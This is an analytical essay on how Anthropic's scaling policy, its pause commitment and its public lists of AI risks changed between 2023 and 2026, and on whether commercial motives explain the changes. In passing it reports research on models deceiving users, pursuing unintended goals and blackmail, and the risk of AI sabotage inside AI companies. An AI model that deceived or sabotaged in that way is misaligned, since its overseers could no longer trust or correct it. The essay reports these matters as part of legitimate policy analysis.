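Core Views said the world might need to halt AI progress if safety proved nearly impossible. The 2023 policy covered only Anthropic but made a firmer promise. The company committed to pause training, delay releases or do both whenever its ability to build more powerful models exceeded its ability to follow its safety rules. It would plan its finances so that it could afford a pause, and customers would keep the models they already had. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a reply to the British government, called the commitment to pause perhaps the most notable part of the policy.

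The pause was supposed to be temporary and to give Anthropic a commercial incentive to solve the safety problem, because it could not resume work on better models until it did. If rivals adopted similar rules, the companies would compete to become safer.

At first, Anthropic would consider loosening its rules because of competition only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and only after consulting governments. It also refused to treat its own models as less dangerous just because other companies' models were equally dangerous, as it feared that doing so would start a "race to the bottom".

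A footnote in version 2.0 weakened that position. If another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, because its models would add little to the existing danger. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to regulate. This footnote already contained most of the reasoning behind the weaker pledge of 2026.

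In January 2026 Amodei called stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". A month later Anthropic issued version 3.0 of its scaling policy, in which it now promises to delay in two situations. The first is when Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model past the automated research threshold, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close. It will then wait until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. The second is when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk. It will then wait until it is at least as careful as they are.

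Neither promise covers a close race against a careless competitor, which is probably when a company would be most tempted to cut corners. They also don't cover a race in which Anthropic can't tell how far ahead it is. The Indian Express article *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* summarised the change as meaning that Anthropic would not stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released one as good or better. In April Anthropic clarified that it was still free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. But it would have that freedom without any policy, and a commitment is meant to bind a company when it would rather continue.

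### Why Anthropic changed the rule

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. Its thresholds had proved ambiguous, especially in biology, where models passed most of the quick tests but longer studies didn't settle how dangerous they were. Governments had acted slowly and shifted their focus to competitiveness. Finally, one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report on protecting models from theft, which judged the highest level of security currently impossible and likely to need help from national security agencies. The company could have written definitions of ASL-4 and ASL-5 that were easy to meet, but thought this would go against the spirit of the policy.

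These reasons rest on an argument about competition. If a careful company pauses while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful company can no longer do useful safety research. Whether this justifies continuing depends on how much the careful company improves everyone else's behaviour. To use invented numbers, suppose Anthropic's models add one percentage point to the chance of catastrophe and everyone else's add five. If Anthropic stops and nothing else changes, the total falls from six points to five. Stopping makes the world more dangerous only if it raises the risk from the others by more than one point. Anthropic says a pause could have this effect but doesn't estimate how large it would be, and it acknowledges that the situation hasn't yet arisen.

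thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replied that Anthropic had broken promises on which people had relied. He gave the company credit for admitting this in advance, but thought it would make future agreements harder, both among AI companies and between companies and governments. This matters for Anthropic's own argument, because the company says that only collective action can contain the risk, and other companies will be less willing to act together if they expect each other to withdraw.

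thezvi also reports the defence of Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change and joined Anthropic after it had made the original commitments. Karnofsky considers the specific commitments a mistake and prefers ambitious goals. Version 3.0 includes such goals in a public roadmap, which Anthropic grades itself against but may revise.

There is some evidence that both the binding rules and the new goals have produced results. Anthropic says the binding rules led it to develop better filters against biological misuse. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months, and GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says such frameworks have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Under the new goals, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company aimed to become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than all the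 participants in its public reward programme combined, and did so nearly three months early. But Anthropic would have wanted to reach that goal anyway. thezvi describes flexibility as the basic principle of the new policy, and a flexible goal is least reliable when meeting it would mean giving up a valuable model.

### From pausing to pacing

In September 2026, Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". The news agency ANI reported that he proposed three steps: placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the first on its own. The other two depend on competitors, as version 3.0 does, but now Amodei was asking them to agree on a slower pace. That is compatible with his January view that one company can't usefully stop alone, but fits less well with his claim then that slowing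 down substantially was untenable.

Anthropic activated part of its policy in November, shortly before its planned stock market listing, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish article relaying a *Financial Times* report. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group chaired by Max Tegmark, condemned Anthropic for racing to build AI that can build itself. This criticism suggests, but doesn't establish, that the activation was related to automated research.

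On 30 November Amodei announced in another essay that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause came nine months after the company withdrew its general promise to stop. Competitors can't easily dismiss it as talk, because new models are what Anthropic sells.

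A pause on general release is still narrower than the 2023 commitment, which also covered training. It keeps a new model away from terrorists who might rent access to it, but if Anthropic continues to develop and use such models internally, the models can still speed up research or be stolen. Anthropic expects that, in the near term, AI systems will have the best opportunities for sabotage inside AI companies.

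## When the categories changed, and why

Between Core Views and the 2026 essay, Anthropic and its staff published several lists of AI risks, including the company's scaling policy. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and a co-founder, gave senators another in his *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum* (2023). Three more followed within about ten weeks in early 2025: Amodei's statement on the AI summit in Paris, Anthropic's (2025) advice to the White House on a national AI Action Plan, and the company's framework for judging harms, *Our approach to understanding and addressing AI harms* (2025).

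The table dates each change by the first of these public documents in which it appears. A change may be older, since someone at Anthropic could have said the same thing earlier in a speech or interview.

| Date | What changed | Author | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Conflicting goals and disruption named as the two sources of risk | Anthropic, Core Views | General public |
| July 2023 | Misuse treated as a danger of its own, and the most urgent one | Amodei, testimony | US senators |
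| September 2023 | Catastrophic risk divided into misuse and autonomous action | Anthropic, scaling policy | Public and other AI companies |
| December 2023 | Nothing new; the March and September lists appear together | Kaplan, written statement | US senators |
| October 2024 | Autocrats' use of AI for propaganda and surveillance becomes a main concern | Amodei, *Machines of Loving Grace* | General readers |
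| February 2025 | Job disruption gets its own heading, beside authoritarian dominance and security risks | Amodei, Paris statement | Governments |
| March 2025 | Misaligned systems left out | Anthropic, Action Plan submission | White House |
| April 2025 | Harms sorted by their effects on people and society | Anthropic, harms framework | Public, researchers and policy experts |
| January 2026 | Five kinds of risk; democracies and AI companies join the possible abusers of power; indirect effects get a category | Amodei, essay | General readers and policymakers |

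### Kaplan's two lists

Kaplan wrote for a Senate forum on "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". Less than five months earlier, Amodei had told a Senate subcommittee that misuse worried him most, but Kaplan returned to the two reasons for concern in Core Views, almost word for word. He shortened the first by leaving out the chess analogy and the warning about AI goals that conflict with people's interests, and kept the point that it may be hard to build steerable systems.

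Later in the same statement, Kaplan described the scaling policy and its division of catastrophic risk into misuse and autonomous action. He didn't explain how the two lists were related. Both include systems that are hard to control, but only the first includes disruption and only the second includes misuse.

At the end of 2023, Anthropic was still using the old list to explain why it existed and was using the new one to decide what its safety rules should cover, so it didn't replace one theory of AI risk with another on a particular day.

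### Three documents in ten weeks

*France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, called the February 2025 summit in Paris a sign that AI was becoming more a source of geopolitical competition than a reason for countries to cooperate. In a statement published by Anthropic, Amodei called the summit a missed opportunity and named three issues for the next one. He said democracies had to keep authoritarian countries from using AI to dominate the world militarily. Governments had to address security risks, including misuse by non-state actors and the autonomous behaviour of powerful AI. They also had to prepare for what might be the largest change to the labour market in history.

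That covers four of the essay's five kinds of risk, eleven months before the essay appeared. Only indirect effects are missing. The danger from authoritarian countries is narrower than in the essay, though, where Amodei also worries about repression at home and about what democracies and AI companies might do.

About three weeks later, in a submission to the White House, Anthropic grouped its advice under national security and American prosperity. It asked for tests of how AI could help people make biological weapons or attack computers, tighter controls on chips, better protection against theft, and more data on jobs. The news site Semafor led with the chip controls and the security tests in *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance* (Jones, 2025).

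The submission never mentions misalignment. It comes closest in the last item of a list about protecting AI companies from theft, which suggests a study of how to ensure "sufficient control over and security of highly agentic models". On LessWrong, a commenter on an automatic repost of Anthropic's announcement wished the company had told the government that things could go wrong by accident, with no evil person involved, and that preventing this might mean changing what companies build as well as testing it afterwards.

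The harms framework of April 2025 also has five categories, but the number is a coincidence. Anthropic sorted harms into physical, psychological, economic and societal effects, and effects on "individual autonomy". Individual autonomy here means people's freedom to make their own decisions, whereas Amodei's autonomy risks come from AI systems that act on their own. Anthropic considers several factors for each effect, including how likely it is, how many people it would reach, how long it would last and how much the technology contributes. Anthropic uses the framework to develop its rules on how customers may use Claude.

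Suppose a scammer uses Claude to empty a retiree's bank account. Under the harms framework, this is an economic harm and probably a psychological one. The scaling policy doesn't cover it because it isn't a catastrophe, and it fits none of the essay's five kinds of risk because nobody is trying to kill thousands or seize power. A company that runs a chatbot for millions of people still needs a rule about it.

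In December 2025, a month before the essay, Anthropic published another list of risks in its Frontier Compliance Framework. It covered cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage and loss of control, and harmful manipulation, but not job loss.

Anthropic used several of these lists at once, so their different purposes explain much of the variation among them. Those purposes explain less about why Amodei's own categories changed. He sorted risks by date in 2023 and by who or what causes them in 2026, so a change of author can't explain that shift.

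### Reasons given and reasons guessed

Amodei's essay doesn't mention Core Views or explain why two sources of risk became five kinds. Amodei and Anthropic gave reasons only for particular steps. In 2023 he put misuse first because it was imminent and severe. Anthropic limited its scaling policy partly to risks it could test for. In the essay, Amodei arrives at the five kinds by asking what a national security adviser would worry about.

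Other explanations are inferences. Anthropic might have learned something new from its models, or come to expect powerful AI sooner. Politics might have changed what was useful to say. The company might also have chosen categories that helped it sell AI.

### What the models showed

New evidence explains the first change best, because Amodei told the Senate that a study of biological misuse had alarmed him. But the study had begun before Anthropic published Core Views in March, so the company already suspected the danger when it described AI risk in a way that excluded misuse. The results can explain why misuse later moved to the top, but not why Core Views omitted it.

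Evidence from models matters less for the other categories. Misaligned systems were on the list from the start, though Amodei had more to say about them because of experiments on deception and blackmail. His fear of autocrats rests largely on China's surveillance and the war in Ukraine, not on findings about Claude. Job disruption had its own heading in the Paris statement before there was much sign of it. A month later, Anthropic still expected that larger economic effects would only start to become visible during 2025, and in January 2026 Amodei agreed that AI probably wasn't displacing workers yet.

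New evidence also can't explain why the Action Plan submission left out misaligned systems. Three weeks earlier, in Paris, Amodei had cited Anthropic's research showing that models could deceive users and pursue unintended goals even after training that seemed harmless, and nobody had refuted that research by the time of the submission.

Reassuring new evidence about alignment doesn't explain the changes well. Anthropic did say in 2023 that it might turn to structural risks if alignment proved easy, and the essay's long sections on power and jobs could be read as that turn. But misuse rose to the top in July 2023, when Anthropic had little idea how hard alignment would be, and in 2026 Amodei still puts autonomy risks first and says they aren't trivial to solve.

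### How soon powerful AI would come

In March 2023 Anthropic thought AI might start to have an enormous impact within a decade. By February 2025 Amodei thought a "country of geniuses" might arrive by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly would by 2030. The Action Plan submission said powerful AI could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027. Anthropic's announcement of the submission was worded less carefully and said the company expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027.

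The expected date had therefore moved much closer by early 2025, but it didn't move closer between then and the essay. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that powerful AI might be one to two years away, which means 2027 or early 2028 and is, if anything, slightly later than he had suggested in Paris. A shorter forecast therefore can't explain what he added in between, such as the danger from democratic governments and AI companies.

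In July 2023, Amodei expected large-scale misuse in two to three years and placed autonomous systems further off. By January 2026, two and a half years had passed, and he thought powerful AI was very likely within the next few. Short, medium and long term would by then have been nearly the same period, which may explain why he stopped sorting risks by date and needed a different way to tell them apart.

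A nearer date also makes job loss a more pressing subject for politicians, which can explain why Amodei wrote a whole section about jobs in 2026. But employment was already on the list in Core Views, which predicted that AI would automate most knowledge work before long, so the nearer date doesn't explain how jobs came to be there.

### "Doomerism" and the politicians

At the start of his essay, Amodei says that worry about AI peaked in 2023 and 2024, when some of the least sensible people got the most attention, often through sensational social media accounts. These people sounded like preachers or science fiction writers and called for extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. He thinks this made a backlash inevitable, turned AI risk into a cultural dispute and left politicians deadlocked. By 2025 and 2026, many political decisions were about AI's opportunities and no longer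 about its risks.

The swing he describes is mainly among politicians. In a footnote, he says the public still seems very concerned about AI, and he thinks people are right to worry about jobs but wrong to worry about water use. The public's concern gives him some hope of a consensus, though it hadn't yet changed policy.

The word "doomerism" is politically useful to Amodei because an official who is tired of prophecies can listen to him without feeling aligned with the people who make them. Amodei reinforces this by asking for rules that are simple and no more burdensome than necessary, and he rejects prophecies of salvation through AI for the same reason. The drawback is that people who share much of his concern, such as thezvi and Greenblatt, object to the label.

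It is less clear that alarmists caused the backlash. Amodei gives no evidence that they did, and near the end of the essay he offers a different explanation, which is that there is so much money to be made from AI that even the simplest restraints struggle to get through. If that is the main obstacle, a calmer tone won't remove it. Anthropic's own record also suggests this. Amodei says the company argued cautiously whether or not AI risk was popular, and federal policymakers still largely rejected its proposals, although California and New York passed transparency laws that it supported.

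Amodei isn't always calm himself. He wants to "jolt people awake", and he discusses the extermination of humanity and the possible end of all life on Earth. He differs from the people he criticises mostly in how much evidence he wants before governments take drastic action.

The political turn can't explain why misuse became a separate category, because the change came first. Amodei separated misuse in July 2023, and Anthropic's scaling policy did the same in September. By his account, worry about AI was at its height in those years. He published his concerns about autocrats in October 2024, a month before Donald Trump won the presidential election. The 2023 testimony also already used the language of national security, in a section called "AI, Biology, and National Security".

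Amodei writes that the backlash was predictable "even then", but he probably wasn't trying to avoid it early on. In July 2023 he asked Congress to consider compulsory safety tests, even if they slowed AI development, and someone trying to avoid a backlash would be unlikely to start with that.

Politics explains the changes in remedies better than it explains the changes in categories. In 2023 Amodei wanted models to pass tests before release. In March 2025 Anthropic asked the government to build up its own ability to test models, and said companies should have to test their systems if evidence of critical security risks emerged. In January 2026 Amodei wanted to start with transparency. He said stronger rules needed stronger evidence, but he had more evidence than in 2023, when he had asked for stricter rules. His more convincing reason was that Anthropic had learned from its own scaling policy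 that rules which seemed important in advance often looked silly later. The dates fit this explanation as well as they fit a retreat under pressure from a hostile government, and both may be true.

The political climate probably also affected the Action Plan submission, in which Anthropic commended the Trump administration's energy policy and wrote of American "dominance". But Amodei had mentioned autonomous systems in Paris after Trump took office, so the audience seems to have mattered more than the date. When the plan appeared, Anthropic welcomed much of it and kept asking for strict chip controls and transparency standards. In October 2025, in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, Amodei stressed how strongly he agreed with Vice President JD Vance's recent comments on AI. His tone towards the administration had become friendlier, but three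 months later he put autonomy risks at the top of his list.

### A company with something to sell

Some of Amodei's categories suit Anthropic's business. If the danger is a hostile country with powerful AI, democracies need powerful AI too, and Anthropic sells it to them. Chip controls also hold back its Chinese competitors. Employers who hear the warning that AI could take half of entry-level office jobs also learn how much work they might soon be able to hand to Claude. Matuschak complained in 2023 that Anthropic ignored its own incentives, and Quartz read the 2026 essay partly as a positioning statement.

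The Action Plan submission is the best support for this charge. Anthropic, which noted that its customers included government agencies, proposed that the government find every case in which federal employees process text, images, audio or video, and add AI to that work. It also called for a national target of 50 gigawatts of new power for the AI industry by 2027. The submission left out the risk most likely to put off a buyer, which is that an AI system might not do what its owner wants.

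Anthropic has been selling Claude since the week after it published Core Views, so dates can't rule out a commercial motive, and that motive alone can't explain much about the timing of the changes. Amodei warned of threats to national security in 2023, before Anthropic had a contract with the Defense Department. He might have been preparing a market, but he was also asking for tests that could have delayed his own products.

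The essay also includes material that goes against Anthropic's commercial interests. Amodei names democratic governments, which are among Anthropic's customers, as the second most worrying group that might abuse AI, and he puts AI companies on the same list. He also supported transparency laws that apply to Anthropic but exempt companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, so the laws don't protect Anthropic from small competitors.

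Several decisions cost Anthropic something, but they aren't equally good evidence of sincerity:

- Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. ChatGPT came out that November and took the market first. The company only began to release Claude once the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed.
- Filters against biological weapons make models more expensive to run. They may also reassure business customers, in which case part of the expense is a marketing cost.
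- Amodei says people warned him that opposing government policy could lead to unfavourable treatment. Anthropic's value soared anyway, so when he wrote the essay his stance had cost the company little that anyone could see.
- Refusing the Pentagon's terms in February 2026 led to the supply chain label and a long court fight. This is the strongest case, because Anthropic knew about the threats before it refused.

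There is also evidence on the other side. Two days before that refusal, Anthropic withdrew its general promise to pause, which would have been its most expensive commitment if it had ever taken effect. The company had arguments for the change, but a company that cared only about its business would have made the same change.

### How to tell motive from belief

A costly decision is good evidence that a company believes its own warnings only if a company that didn't believe them would have avoided it. Many companies that didn't believe their warnings would still pay for filters, since a scandal would cost more. Few would risk a government blacklist over two uses of their product, although even that might win them customers who distrust the Pentagon.

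Internal documents would be more useful. If Anthropic's private forecasts of job loss or biological risk matched its public statements, and staff wrote them before anyone thought about publicity, that would suggest the company believed what it said. If drafts of the Action Plan submission discussed misaligned systems and someone removed the passage, the reason given would matter, because the published text would be the same whether the aim was to save space, persuade a hostile reader or protect sales.

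Anthropic has also submitted a draft prospectus for its stock market listing to American regulators. Investors can sue a company whose prospectus misleads them, so Anthropic has a reason to describe risks accurately there. If the prospectus described loss of control or a public backlash over jobs as remote while the chief executive called them urgent, the difference would need explaining. Agreement would prove less, because lawyers tend to list every risk they can think of.

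Future choices could help too. If Anthropic found in its Economic Index that the customers who use Claude the most were cutting the most jobs, it would have to decide whether to publish this. Congress might propose a safety law that slowed Anthropic more than its rivals. Amodei's support for chip controls would be more impressive if the controls started to raise his own costs.

None of this would show whether the beliefs are independent of the business. People who thought nobody should build powerful AI were unlikely to join a company that builds it. Those who did join have spent years acting on the view that a careful company should take part, and many have staked a fortune on it. They could be sincere and still find some risks easier to see than others.
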